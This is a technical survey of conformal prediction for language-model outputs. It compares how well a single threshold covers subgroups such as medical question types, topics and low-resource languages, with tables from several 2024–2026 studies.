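A long answer to a medical question can make more than a dozen claims, so the system must filter claims rather than choose among options. Studies of such answers do not show that specialised questions as a class are undercovered. With a single threshold and an 80% target, coverage was about the same for different kinds of medical question, and above the target for experts' questions on biology and medicine. Coverage gaps of 7 to 15 percentage points appeared elsewhere, for instance in medical answers whose wording suggested a high risk of error and in answers about artworks. The more general problem was that filtering removed too much text. In one test, the filter deleted about 98% of the claims to meet a 90% target on medical questions.

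### Labelling medical claims against a reference answer

MedLFQA, a benchmark of medical questions that call for long answers, combines four older collections: HealthSearchQA (3,047 questions), K-QA (1,077), MedicationQA (627) and LiveQA (100). Each question has a reference answer written by a person or a language model. In K-QA, doctors wrote 201 of the reference answers and a language model wrote the rest.

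Cherian and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo to answer the questions and GPT-4o to split the answers into claims. They then used GPT-3.5-Turbo to check whether the reference answer supported each claim. As in the biography experiment, a correct claim counts as false if it is missing from the reference answer, so a group of questions could look undercovered only because its reference answers are brief.

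The filter aimed for a 90% chance that an answer contained no unsupported claims. With the frequency score, it kept 24% of the claims on average. The researchers then combined that score with the three scores from their biography experiment that take less compute, again choosing the weights to keep as many claims as possible, and the filter kept 39%.

One question in MedicationQA is how often people need a shingles vaccine. A single threshold with a 90% target removed almost the whole answer. Using the combined score and lowering the guaranteed probability to 63% kept nearly all of it.

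These results show heavy deletion, but they don't measure the coverage gap under a single threshold. The retention experiments used a threshold that varied with the question's source, among other features, which guarantees coverage within each source. A comparison by source would also have little data on LiveQA, which would contribute only about ten questions to a test set of 500.

### How an empty answer counts as a success

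Since an empty answer meets the guarantee, a filter can meet any target by deleting everything. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, separate the two ways of succeeding:

success rate = share of empty answers + share of non-empty answers × share of those that are fully supported.

They tested GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, on 60 questions from Natural Questions. The model could search Wikipedia up to three times before answering. At a 95% target, only 17% of the filtered answers contained any claims, and 89% of those were fully supported. The success rate was therefore about

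0.83 + 0.17 × 0.89 = 0.98.

Out of 1,000 such questions, about 830 would get an empty answer, 150 would get a fully supported answer and 20 would get an answer with an unsupported claim. The system would score 980 successes, including the 830 empty answers. Users who received text would get a fully supported answer less often than the 95% target suggests. The 89% figure is uncertain because it depends on only about ten different questions.

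The filter was especially strict because, with only 30 calibration questions, a 95% target sets the threshold at the highest of the 30 conformity scores. But in larger tests, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, also found that filtering at high targets often produced empty or uninformative answers. They recommend reporting the share of non-empty answers and the success rate among only those answers.

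### Medical answers under a single threshold

*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* reports coverage by group for 2,000 MedLFQA answers with about 17 claims each. The researchers used 1,500 answers for calibration and 500 for testing, and averaged the results over 30 trials. They compared a single threshold, Cherian and colleagues' varying threshold, and their own method, MACI.

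In its basic form, MACI works as follows.

1. Three large open models each estimate the probability that a claim is true, and the method takes a weighted average.
2. It ranks the claims from most to least likely and multiplies the probabilities together one by one. Probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60 give running products of 0.95, 0.86, 0.68 and 0.41.
3. It keeps claims for as long as the product stays at or above a threshold. A threshold of 0.6 would keep the first three claims here.
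4. Each group has its own threshold, calibrated on answers from that group.

If the claims were independent and the probabilities accurate, the running product would be the chance that all the claims kept so far are true. The product uses more information than the usual conformity score, which depends only on the highest-scoring false claim.

The researchers grouped the questions by type of request and by risk score. They used keywords in each question to identify whether the user wanted information, an interpretation of a symptom or advice on what to do. The risk score was based mostly on the answer's wording. It rose with length, lists, numbers and absolute terms such as "always" or "cure", and fell when the text cited evidence. The table shows coverage at an 80% target.

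| MedLFQA group | Single threshold | Cherian and colleagues' varying threshold | MACI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 80% | 81% | 80% |
| Wants information | 81% | 76% | 80% |
| Wants an interpretation | 80% | 84% | 79% |
| Wants advice on action | 79% | 85% | 80% |
| Low-risk wording | 84% | 83% | 79% |
| Medium-risk wording | 83% | 81% | 79% |
| High-risk wording | 73% | 78% | 80% |

With a single threshold, the purpose of the question barely affected coverage. Only high-risk answers were clearly undercovered, by seven points. Length may explain much of this gap, since a longer answer has more chances to include a false claim that scores highly.

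The seven-point gap is probably real. The overall coverage is consistent with three equal risk groups of about 667 answers each. If the trials re-split the same 2,000 answers, the standard error for a group would be about 1.7 points, and the gap would be about four times that.

Cherian and colleagues' method narrowed the coverage gap for high-risk answers, but coverage for informational questions fell from one point above the target with a single threshold to four points below it. Varying the threshold can therefore create a gap in a group that the method does not explicitly protect.

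The single threshold kept 6% of the claims, or about one per answer, while Cherian and colleagues' method kept 56% and MACI kept 71%. At a 90% target, the single threshold kept 2%. One claim is about 6% of a 17-claim answer, so if every answer were that long, at most about a third could have kept any claims. The gap for high-risk answers was only two points at the 90% target and one point at 95%, and coverage cannot differ much between groups when the filter deletes nearly everything in all of them.

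In a second comparison, all three methods used the same frequency score. For high-risk answers at the 80% target, the single threshold still kept 6%, while Cherian and colleagues' method kept 43% and MACI kept 58%. Better verifier models therefore explain little of MACI's advantage. The single threshold's low retention is surprising, because varying the threshold usually moves deletions from one group to another and reduces the total far less than it did here. The single threshold may have performed unusually badly because of something specific to this implementation, so 6% is a poor guide to how much text such a filter must delete.

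The study also extends the page-view experiment by allowing no false claims. On 2,000 of the same biographies, with an 80% target, the single threshold gave 74% coverage for the people with the fewest page views and 85% for those with the most. The least-viewed group was undercovered even though the filter kept only 2% to 3% of the claims in either group.

Separate thresholds became less dependable when the researchers divided answers into 24 risk groups. Average coverage stayed near the target, but coverage in individual runs varied widely. If 1,500 calibration answers were spread evenly over 24 groups, each threshold would come from about 62 answers, and coverage at an 80% target would have a standard deviation of about five percentage points. Sharing thresholds among similar groups made coverage steadier but moved some groups' average coverage away from the target.

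### Questions written by experts

The same study used ExpertQA, for which 484 experts in 32 fields wrote questions from their own work. The experts also checked the claims in the answers, so ExpertQA's labels are more trustworthy than MedLFQA's. The 2,000 answers in the test had about six claims each.

At an 80% target, the single threshold overcovered all three subject groups, with coverage of 92% for biology and medicine, 91% for technology and science, and 90% for other fields. It kept only about 13% of the claims. MACI kept 45% with 80% overall coverage, so the single threshold deleted far more claims than the target required.

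Raising the target from 80% to 90% or 95% hardly changed the single threshold's results, with overall coverage at 91% and retention at 13% each time. Every subject group therefore had coverage below the 95% target, including biology and medicine at 92%.

A correctly applied conformal threshold should not average 91% coverage at a 95% target when calibration and test questions come from the same source. Tied scores are a likely explanation. The paper defines thresholds between 0 and 1, and the filter keeps claims that score at or above the threshold, so even the strictest threshold keeps a false claim with a score of 1. If 9% of answers contained such a claim, coverage could not exceed 91%. If using the next lower score as the threshold gave less than 80% coverage, the threshold would be 1 for all three targets.

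The shortfall at 95% is thus weak evidence that specialised questions need a stricter threshold than other questions. ExpertQA contains only expert questions, so it cannot show how well they would be covered in a mix with everyday ones. MACI did reach 95% coverage but kept only 10% of the claims.

### Artworks, landmarks and other general topics

Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, found larger gaps between general topics. They generated 300 long answers in each of eight categories and had GPT-4o label the claims. When people checked 40 of those labels, most disagreements were over correct claims GPT-4o had marked false.

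Their main measure, coverage bias, is the average distance between a category's coverage and the target, which Liu and Wu call mean absolute error. Unlike Liu and Wu, they also report each category's coverage, which shows whether it is above or below the target.

Their adaptive method represents each prompt's meaning as 32 numbers, which a small neural network uses to predict the threshold the prompt will need. The method does not use the category labels. It divides the claim scores by the predicted threshold and sets one conformal threshold on the rescaled scores. The researchers used 30% of the data to train the network, 40% for calibration and 30% for testing, and repeated this 100 times. The table shows coverage at an 80% target for two of the answering models, Mistral 7B and Google's Gemma 3 12B.

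| Category | Mistral, single threshold | Mistral, adaptive | Gemma, single threshold | Gemma, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artworks | 75.5% | 81.1% | 65.1% | 81.2% |
| Landmarks | 73.3% | 79.0% | 79.8% | 79.3% |
| Events | 78.0% | 81.5% | 74.0% | 77.7% |
| Biographies | 81.4% | 79.5% | 75.4% | 79.8% |
| Cities | 79.3% | 79.9% | 86.1% | 81.4% |
| Movies | 83.6% | 79.1% | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| Books | 84.3% | 80.9% | 86.1% | 81.0% |
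| Inventions | 85.6% | 81.0% | 86.1% | 80.1% |
| Coverage bias, in points | 3.60 | 0.87 | 6.45 | 0.85 |

The adaptive method reduced coverage bias by 76% for Mistral and 87% for Gemma. Separate thresholds for the eight categories did slightly better, with biases of 0.33 and 0.50 points, but they require knowing each prompt's category.

The 15-point gap for artworks with Gemma is more than five standard errors from zero. Mistral's seven-point gap for landmarks is less certain, at about 2.6 standard errors, and is the largest of eight gaps. With 300 prompts per category, chance alone would give a single threshold a coverage bias of about 1.7 points. The tests also reuse the same prompts in different splits, so a threshold that adapts to a category can partly fit the peculiarities of those 300 prompts. The improvement would probably be somewhat smaller on new prompts, especially for Mistral.

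The undercovered categories depended on the model. Landmarks had the lowest coverage with Mistral but almost exactly the target coverage with Gemma, while cities were overcovered only with Gemma. A developer could not safely apply a list of weak topics from one model to another. The results show that coverage varies by topic, but these are not specialist subjects, so they don't establish that expert topics do worse. In a side test with multiple-choice questions, a pooled threshold overcovered professional medicine and undercovered clinical knowledge.

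With a single threshold, the filter deleted between 79% and 90% of the claims, depending on the model and category, and kept an average of 3.7 claims per answer for Mistral and 4.6 for Gemma. The adaptive method kept about as many, 3.7 and 4.8, so it improved coverage without deleting more overall. But it shifted deletions between categories. For Gemma, the share of claims removed rose from 81% to 89% for artworks and fell from 88% to 83% for inventions.

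## Languages with less training data

Software can identify the language of a prompt before the model answers, so language is one of the easier groupings to measure and calibrate separately. The most detailed study used a simple classifier, rather than a language model, on 16 languages spoken in Africa. A single threshold gave 90% coverage overall but only 77.5% for Somali. Separate thresholds brought every language close to the target, but the system then had to pass 43% of Somali articles to a person. Gaps in coverage between languages are only loosely related to the amount of training data, and they change with the model and the task. Almost all the evidence comes from classification and translation scoring.

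### Intervals for translation scores

Automatic metrics such as COMET predict the score a human judge would give a machine translation. In an early test of coverage by language, Zerva and Martins (2024), in *Conformalizing Machine Translation Evaluation*, put a conformal interval around each predicted score. For most of their methods, the conformity score was

|human score − predicted score| / δ,

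where δ is an estimate of how uncertain the prediction is. With a threshold of q, the interval extends qδ on either side of the predicted score. Coverage is the share of translations whose human score falls inside the interval.

The test covered 16 language pairs (nine into English and seven out of English) and five ways of estimating uncertainty. At a 90% target, overall coverage was between 89.9% and 91.3% for every method, but coverage for individual pairs varied much more. The averages in the table are simple means of the published figures for each pair.

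| How the method estimates uncertainty | Average, into English | Average, out of English | Lowest pair, one threshold | Lowest pair, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts percentiles of the score (quantile regression) | 86.1% | 97.1% | 79.3% (Tamil to English) | 88.0% |
| Repeats the prediction with random parts of the network switched off (Monte Carlo dropout) | 85.0% | 96.4% | 80.9% (Tamil to English) | 89.0% |
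| Compares five separately trained networks (deep ensembles) | 88.4% | 94.9% | 82.5% (Polish to English) | 88.3% |
| Trains the network to output its own variance (heteroscedastic regression) | 90.1% | 88.3% | 86.2% (English to Russian) | 88.4% |
| Trains a second model to predict the error (direct uncertainty prediction) | 86.0% | 92.5% | 78.6% (Pashto to English) | 87.7% |

Four of the five methods gave too little coverage for translations into English and too much for translations out of English. Zerva and Martins name direct uncertainty prediction as the exception, but in their figures it appears to be heteroscedastic regression.

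A shortage of training data does not explain this pattern. With quantile regression, coverage was 79.3% from Tamil to English but 97.0% from English to Tamil. Coverage also fell below the target from German and Russian to English, at 88.0% and 85.1%. The gaps also cannot come from some pairs having few calibration examples, because the researchers sampled equally from every pair.

The gaps were larger for bad translations. Zerva and Martins standardised the human scores for each judge, so a score of −1.5 is roughly 1.5 standard deviations worse than average. With Monte Carlo dropout, coverage fell below 50% for translations with a predicted score below −1.5. Developers most need to know whether a person should step in for translations like these. Separate thresholds for different levels of predicted quality corrected the undercoverage. The length and grammatical complexity of the source sentence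 made little difference to coverage.

### One threshold for 16 languages

Vangala and Vangala (2026), in *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, studied a system that labels a text automatically only when its prediction set contains exactly one label, and passes every other text to a person. The aim was for at most 10% of all texts to get a wrong automatic label. Whenever an automatic label is wrong, the prediction set has missed the correct label, so 90% coverage is enough to meet this aim.

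The experiments used two collections. MasakhaNEWS has news articles in 16 languages, including English, sorted into seven topics. AfriSenti has tweets labelled positive, negative or neutral, in 12 languages with training data and two without, Oromo and Tigrinya. Each collection had its own classifier, trained on all the available languages together. The classifier was a logistic regression on words and short strings of letters, weighted by how distinctive they were. Training took less than four minutes on a single processor core. Accuracy averaged 87.6% on the news and 62.9% on the tweets.

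The conformity score was one minus the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. Vangala and Vangala randomly split each language's held-out texts into calibration and test halves 30 times. A single threshold gave average coverage of 90.2% on the news and 90.1% on the tweets. The table shows five of the news languages.

| News language | Coverage, one threshold | Share passed to a person, separate thresholds |
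|---|---|---|
| Somali | 77.5% | 42.9% |
| Tigrinya | 83.7% | 26.4% |
| Swahili | 86.8% | 16.5% |
| chiShona | 93.8% | under 5% |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 96.4% | under 8% |

On the tweets, coverage was more than two points below the target in seven of the 12 trained languages, but about 93% in Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. Separate thresholds brought coverage to between 89.1% and 91.0% in every news language and between 90.0% and 91.0% in every tweet language.

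Somali's gap of 12.5 points is too large to be chance. Coverage for Somali had a standard deviation of 1.9 points across the random splits. When the test set is a random half of the texts and the threshold hardly changes, this standard deviation is about the same as the standard error from using all the texts once, so the gap is more than six standard errors. Tigrinya's gap is about three standard errors. Swahili's is about two, which is weak evidence in a comparison of 16 languages.

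Under the single threshold, the system labelled 90.5% of Somali articles automatically and got 20.5% of those wrong, so about 19% of all Somali articles got a wrong label, nearly twice the promised limit of 10%. With a separate threshold, it labelled 57.1% automatically and got 5.6% of those wrong, or about 3% of all Somali articles. This is well under the limit because most of the sets that missed the correct label had several labels or none, and the system sent those articles to a person. A developer who cared only about wrong automatic labels could have sent fewer articles to a person.

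Separate thresholds raised the overall share of news articles passed to a person from 6.6% to 10.1%. For tweets, the overall share fell slightly, from 59.4% to 58.4%, but it varied widely by language. It was about 85% for Amharic and Xitsonga and 35% for Igbo.

The single threshold covered 77.5% and 81.2% of tweets in the two languages without training data. Its calibration set contained no tweets in either language, so the marginal guarantee did not apply to them. The few labels the system gave automatically were no better than guesses, with 33.8% correct in Oromo and 37.6% in Tigrinya. Because the system labelled so few tweets, wrong automatic labels made up only about 6% of all Oromo tweets. A system can therefore meet a limit on wrong labels as a share of all texts even when its labels are no better than guesses.

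### The same test on a language model

*One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applied the same conformal method to GPT-6 Luna, using an OpenAI interface that returns a probability for each option of a multiple-choice question. The first task, from the MASSIVE dataset, was to identify which of 59 things a user wanted a voice assistant to do, with 150 requests translated into 51 languages. The second, from XNLI, was to say whether one sentence follows from another, with 300 sentence pairs in 15 languages.

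With one threshold and a 90% target, coverage was below 90% in 16 of the 51 MASSIVE languages and seven of the 15 XNLI languages. On MASSIVE, coverage was 93% in English, 87% in Swahili and 86% in Javanese, and was lowest in Khmer, at 84%.

These differences are much less certain than the Somali gap. With 150 requests per language, the standard error is about 2.3 points. If true coverage were 91% everywhere and the measurements were independent, about 17 languages would fall below 90% by chance, and the lowest would be around 86%. Chance differences should be somewhat smaller here because every language had the same requests. Khmer, Javanese and Swahili were among the four languages in which the model was least accurate on a separate sample of 1,000 requests, so their gaps are plausible, though imprecisely measured.

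Separate thresholds raised average coverage to at least 91% in every MASSIVE language but made the sets much less useful in some of them. The share of requests with a single-label set fell from 27% to 7% in Swahili and from 22% to 5% in Javanese, while it rose from 53% to 56% in English. Part of this drop is specific to the interface, which rounds probabilities to two decimal places. In one split, 42 of the 51 thresholds admitted every option with a probability of at least 0.01. A different conformity score reduced the problem. With that score, separate thresholds widened English's lead over the lowest language in the share of single-label sets from 30 to 35 points, compared with 30 to 51 points with the original score.

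### How many labels each language needs

Vangala and Vangala also calibrated each language on as few as 20 labelled texts. Coverage still averaged 90.4%, but its standard deviation across random samples was six points. This fell to about three points with 100 texts and two with 200.

These results closely match the Beta distribution that theory predicts, which for 20 calibration texts has a mean of 90.5% and a standard deviation of 6.3 points. About one threshold in 14 would have true coverage below 80%. These failures don't show in the average because other thresholds have higher coverage than necessary. The system also passed more news articles to a person when it had fewer labels, 17.5% with 20 labels per language compared with 10.9% with the full calibration half. Vangala and Vangala recommend 100 to 200 labels per language.

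More labels do not help if they come from the wrong source. Vangala and Vangala calibrated on AfriSenti's official development set and tested on its official test set. Coverage was 79.8% for Moroccan Arabic and 84.8% for both Algerian Arabic and Nigerian Pidgin, even though each language had its own threshold.

This is a failure of exchangeability rather than a result of averaging across languages, because Moroccan Arabic had its own threshold. When the researchers shuffled the same tweets and split them at random, coverage returned to 90% in all three languages, so the tweets in the two official sets must differ in a way that affects the conformity scores. The official split of the news articles did not cause this problem. A developer can fix an averaging problem by setting a separate threshold for each language, but fixing a failure of exchangeability like this one requires labeled examples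 of the texts the system will receive.

### Thresholds calibrated on English

The easiest option for a developer is to calibrate on English and use the same threshold for every language. Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) tested this in *XDecideBench* with decision models, which are mostly language models fine-tuned to return a probability for each option of a question. They calibrated a 90% conformal threshold on 250 English examples from XNLI and applied it to translations into 11 other languages.

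For six models, coverage was 90% to 92% in English. It fell to between 80% and 83% in a group of languages common on the web, including German and French, and to between 65% and 76% in Hindi, Swahili, Thai and Urdu. Each of these last four languages makes up at most 0.36% of pages in Common Crawl, a large archive of the web. A seventh model, GPT-6 Luna, kept coverage between 85% and 93% by returning larger prediction sets.

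These gaps are much larger than those Yao and colleagues found with a pooled threshold. The guarantee does not apply because the calibration set contains no examples in the language being tested, as with thresholds calibrated on a different exam subject.

Developers often use an ordinary confidence threshold instead of a conformal one. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 decision models in 14 languages. For each model, they found the lowest threshold at which the accepted answers were 95% accurate in English, then applied it to the same questions in other languages. This procedure doesn't correct for sampling error and has no conformal guarantee, even in English. It also controls accuracy among accepted answers rather than coverage.

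| Language | Change in accuracy from English, in points | Change in confidence from English, in points | Accuracy of accepted answers at the English threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | 93.6% |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | 91.8% |
| Hindi | −4.8 | −2.9 | 91.3% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% |
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% |
| Average of 13 languages | −3.5 | −1.8 | 92.6% |

In Tamil, the error rate among accepted answers was twice what the developer intended. New thresholds based on 500 labels per language restored average accuracy to 94.9%, and thresholds based on 50 labels restored it to 93.7%. But to reach 95% accuracy in Tamil, the model could answer only 60% of questions, compared with 85% in English.

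How much accuracy drops in Tamil depends heavily on the underlying model. Eight of the 25 models were built on Alibaba's Qwen3.8, and their accuracy fell by 14 to 18 points. The other 17 lost three to six points.

The true losses may be larger than those in the table, because a language model translated about a fifth of the questions. Du and colleagues compared machine and human translations of the same questions, and the models were more accurate on the machine translations in all 23 comparisons. In Tamil, the loss on a reading test was 15.3 points with human translations and 6.2 points with machine translations.

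### Two meanings of coverage

In their main experiment, Yao and colleagues use "coverage" to mean the share of requests that a system handles without passing them to a person. This usage is standard in research on selective answering, but it differs from conformal coverage. A system that handles few requests but gets them right has low coverage in this sense without violating any guarantee about errors.

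Researchers sent 1,000 requests from the MASSIVE dataset in each of 51 languages to three commercial decision models and accepted an answer if its probability was at least 0.9. They fixed this threshold in advance, without a calibration set or a conformal guarantee. GPT-6 Luna's answers were accepted for 59% of English requests, 36% of Swahili requests and 27% of Javanese requests. About 5% of the accepted English answers and 6% of the accepted Swahili answers were wrong, so accepted wrong answers made up 3% of all English requests and 2% of all Swahili requests.

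Lower accuracy explains only part of this difference. Among requests that a model answered correctly in both languages, it handled the English version more often, by an average of 9 to 12 points depending on the model. Translating each request into English first reduced that gap to about one point.

The gap followed language resources only loosely. In a smaller sample, Yao and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.57 between the gap and a five-class rating of how much data and software exists for each language. From the least to the best resourced class, the share of requests GPT-6 Luna handled was on average 17, 22, 12, 7 and 8 percentage points lower than in English. The share also varied by model. In the larger sample, the three models handled 33%, 46% and 66% of Tamil requests.

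### Why languages need different thresholds

Lower accuracy can create a coverage gap even when a model's probabilities are perfectly calibrated. A fixed cutoff can leave only the top label in the set whether that label has a probability of 95% or 50%, so coverage tends to be lower in languages where the model is less sure. Consistent with this, Vangala and Vangala found that under separate thresholds the system passed more texts to a person in languages where the classifier was less accurate. The rank correlation between accuracy and the share of texts passed to a person was −0.70 on the news and −0.97 on the tweets.

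The problem gets worse when a model's confidence doesn't fall along with its accuracy, because wrong answers then pass a threshold that would have stopped them in English. Du and colleagues found that confidence fell only about half as much as accuracy. The effect also depends on the task. Using a threshold set in English to allow 5% errors, Šuppa and Kopčan found error rates of 8% to 12% among accepted answers in German and French on XNLI. On MASSIVE, error rates mostly stayed near 5%, but the models accepted fewer answers. One model, Jev, accepted 47% in English and 11% in Swahili.

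Accuracy and the quality of confidence can also vary independently. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured calibration error, the average difference between a model's confidence and its accuracy, on four-option exam questions. Meta's LLaMA3 got 44% right in German and 27% in Yoruba, close to guessing, but its calibration error was 26 points in German and only 8 in Yoruba. LLaMA3 tended to be underconfident outside English, while Aya, a model designed for many languages, was overconfident in all of them.

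A pooled threshold covers a harder language less often than an easier one, and the gap widens when the harder language supplies few of the calibration examples. Suppose conformity scores follow exponential distributions and are twice as high on average in the harder language. If each language supplies half the calibration examples, a 90% pooled threshold gives about 83% coverage in the harder language. If the harder language supplies only 5%, its coverage is about 70%, and if it supplies none, 68%. Equal shares therefore reduce the gap without removing it, which fits the results of Zerva and Martins and of Yao and colleagues, who both gave every language or language pair equal weight.

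A separate threshold restores coverage whichever of these causes is responsible, provided that the labels are representative. As usual, though, the sets become larger or people have more work to do.

### Free text in other languages

No published study appears to have measured conformal coverage by language for sampled answers or filtered claims. The English and Arabic medical benchmarks do not provide this measurement, because they were multiple-choice tests with different questions, and *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* calibrated each language separately.

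The nearest evidence comes from work on predicting whether a model will succeed. In *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026), Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues translated 3,000 competition mathematics problems from English into nine other languages. Eight configurations of small open models wrote five solutions to each problem in each language. The researchers then trained linear predictors to estimate the chance of a correct solution from a model's activations before it began writing.

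Predictors trained on English still separated easier problems from harder ones in other languages, but their probabilities matched actual success rates less closely. Spreading the same number of training examples across all ten languages reduced calibration error by 38% to 69%, depending on the model. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that confidence was less reliable outside English for open-ended questions and step-by-step reasoning. A threshold on such scores could easily undercover some languages, but neither study set a conformal threshold or measured coverage.

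Short reference texts are already a concern with the English biographies. They could distort a test of claim filtering even more in other languages, because the Swahili article about a person, for example, may be much shorter than the English one.

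## How the gaps compare and how far they can be trusted

When one threshold was used for every prompt, coverage for the worst-covered groups in these studies was mostly between about 4 and 34 percentage points below the target. The shortfall was up to 15 points for groups that a developer could name in advance, such as surgery questions or Somali news, and at least 12 points for groups built from a model's own scores. These ranges overlap, and some of the difference between them comes from the targets the researchers chose. Wrong labels could explain part of the gap in biographies of obscure people. Nearly all the measurements come from older or smaller models, and a better model could widen a gap or close it.

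### The results side by side

Testoni and Calixto (2025) tested larger models in *Mind the Gap*. They gave 870 clinical exam questions, 145 from each of six specialties, to three open models with 70 billion parameters. They had each model answer every question 20 times and built prediction sets from the answers, aiming for 90% coverage.

The table lists the lowest or rarest group in each study. The last column divides the group's error rate by the rate the target permits, so 2 means twice the permitted rate. Each row reflects a single threshold except Liu and Wu's, which comes from quantile regression and is also the only one that gives an error without a published direction.

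| Study and task | Model | Target | Overall coverage | Group | Group coverage | Share of the mix, and test items where known | Errors relative to the permitted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cherian and colleagues, biographies | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 90% | Plotted only | Under 100 page views | Plotted only | 1.5%, about 37 per trial | Unknown |
| Liu and Wu, biographies | Mistral 7B | 90% | About 90% | Fewest Wikidata properties | 6.6 points off target | At least 10%, at least 171 | 1.7 if undercovered |
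| Rubashevskii and colleagues, long answers | Gemma 3 12B | 80% | 80% | Artworks | 65.1% | 12.5%, 300 in all | 1.7 |
| Ye and colleagues, trivia | Llama 3 8B | 80% | 80.0% | Hardest, by model outputs | 65.1% | About 7.5% | 1.7 |
| Ye and colleagues, mathematics | Llama 3 8B | 95% | 95.1% | Hardest fifth, by verifier loss | 79.9% | 20%, about 132 | 4.0 |
| Ye and colleagues, mathematics | Llama 3 8B | 90% | 90.4% | Hardest fifth, by verifier loss | 56.4% | 20%, about 132 | 4.4 |
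| Ye and colleagues, image captions | Qwen2-VL-7B | 97% | 95.6% | Hardest fifth, by verifier loss | 85.2% | 20% | 4.9 |
| Mariya, Arabic medical exam | Qwen2.5-7B | 90% | About 90% | Surgery | 78.3% | 2.6%, 128 | 2.2 |
| Testoni and Calixto, clinical exam | OpenBioLLM 70B | 90% | 90.1% | Infectious diseases | 86.2% | 17%, 145 | 1.4 |
| Testoni and Calixto, clinical exam | Llama 3.1 70B | 90% | 85.5% | Infectious diseases | 83.3% | 17%, 145 | 1.7 |
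| Zerva and Martins, translation scores | Quality metric | 90% | 90–91% | Tamil to English | 79.3% | One of 16 language pairs | 2.1 |
| Vangala and Vangala, news topics | Logistic regression | 90% | 90.2% | Somali | 77.5% | One of 16 languages | 2.3 |
| Yao and colleagues, assistant requests | GPT-6 Luna | 90% | 91% | Khmer | 84% | 2%, 150 in all | 1.6 |

Most rows show the lowest of several groups, so they make the gaps look somewhat larger than they are. In Testoni and Calixto's test, chance could explain all the differences between specialties. If each model's true coverage were the same in every specialty, the highest and lowest measured coverage among six groups of 145 questions each would typically be five to seven points apart. The actual differences were 5.5 points for DeepSeek-R1-70B, 6.2 for OpenBioLLM and 6.4 for Llama 3.1.

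Llama 3.1's larger problem was its overall coverage, about four standard errors below the target. Testoni and Calixto attribute this to overconfidence and poor generalisation from the calibration data. The sampling limit may also have contributed, because an option that never appeared in the model's 20 samples could not enter the set. Llama 3.1's sets contained only 1.08 options on average. DeepSeek-R1 had 93.8% coverage overall and at least 91% in every specialty.

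### Percentage points and multiples

The trivia, artwork and 95%-target mathematics rows all show gaps of about 15 points. For trivia and artwork, the group's error rate is 35% instead of 20%. For mathematics it is 20% instead of 5%, so users with hard problems get four times as many failures as they would expect from the guarantee.

When overall coverage is on target, the multiple also equals the group's share of all failures divided by its share of all prompts. The hardest fifth of mathematics problems, with a multiple of 4.0, therefore produced about 80% of the failures. The hard trivia questions were about 7.5% of the mix and produced about 13% of its failures.

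Results from Ye and colleagues at other targets show how much the choice of target matters. Each cell gives the worst group's gap in points under a single threshold, followed by the multiple.

| Target | TriviaQA | GSM8K | Synthetic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | – | 15 (4.0) | – |
| 90% | – | 34 (4.4) | 33 (4.3) |
| 85% | – | 57 (4.8) | 39 (3.6) |
| 80% | 15 (1.7) | 62 (4.1) | 42 (3.1) |
| 75% | 18 (1.7) | 62 (3.5) | 43 (2.7) |
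| 70% | 21 (1.7) | 60 (3.0) | 43 (2.4) |

On GSM8K, loosening the target from 95% to 80% quadrupled the gap in percentage points but hardly changed the multiple. If the overall target holds, a group that makes up a fifth of the prompts can have at most five times the permitted error rate, and the hardest problems were close to that limit at an 85% target. At lower targets, most of the hardest problems were already failing, so additional failures increasingly came from other groups and the multiple fell.

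Claim filtering can behave differently, because a strict target can leave so little text that coverage can hardly differ between groups.

The two measures can therefore rank the same results differently. Both also vary with the target, so studies can be compared fairly only at the same target. At 90%, the surgery, Tamil and Somali gaps are all between 10 and 13 points, and their error rates are about twice what the target permits. The GSM8K gap is nearly three times as large.

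### Why some gaps are larger

A single threshold works well if a score means the same thing in every group. Separating right answers from wrong ones within a group doesn't ensure this. In Testoni and Calixto's comparison, Llama 3.2 3B was the best model at giving its wrong answers higher uncertainty than its right ones, although it got only about half of the questions in the common specialties right. It was also among the worst calibrated, meaning its stated uncertainty matched its actual error rate poorly. A score like this can rank answers correctly within each specialty and still need a different threshold for each.

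Changing the score does not necessarily help. *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* compared the frequency score with the probability the model gave to a claim being true and with the model's stated confidence. After histogram binning, the worst-group errors for Llama 2's claims were about 28, 26 and 26 percentage points, respectively. The error for stated confidence across all claims was only about one point, so the overall figure did not reveal the large error in the worst group.

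Yao and colleagues also tried a second conformity score, which adds the probabilities of the options ranked above the correct one to a random fraction of the correct option's probability. With this score, the lowest coverage for any language was 85% instead of 84%, but 24 of the 51 languages fell below the target instead of 16. With only 150 requests per language, many of these differences may be due to chance.

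How researchers form the groups matters at least as much. Grouping prompts by the model's own scores gathers the failures into one group, while grouping by subject or language mixes easy and hard prompts. Gaps of 10 to 15 points are therefore more surprising for a subject or language than for a group selected by the model's scores.

A group's share of the calibration data also affects its gap, because a small group has little influence on the pooled threshold. In the earlier two-language example, cutting the harder language's share from half to 5% raised its error rate from 1.7 to 3 times the permitted rate, although the model was no worse at the language than before.

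A topic's rarity is a poor substitute for measuring its coverage. Lingala had the smallest training set of the news languages that Vangala and Vangala tested, with 608 articles, but its coverage was not more than two points below the target, while coverage for Somali, Tigrinya and Swahili was. Less common medical specialties were not always harder either. Llama 3.1 70B got 87% to 93% of questions right in biomedical engineering, clinical laboratory science, clinical psychology and occupational therapy, compared with 75% to 85% in the six common specialties. The two sets of questions came from different exams, so this doesn't show that the rarer subjects are easier in general.

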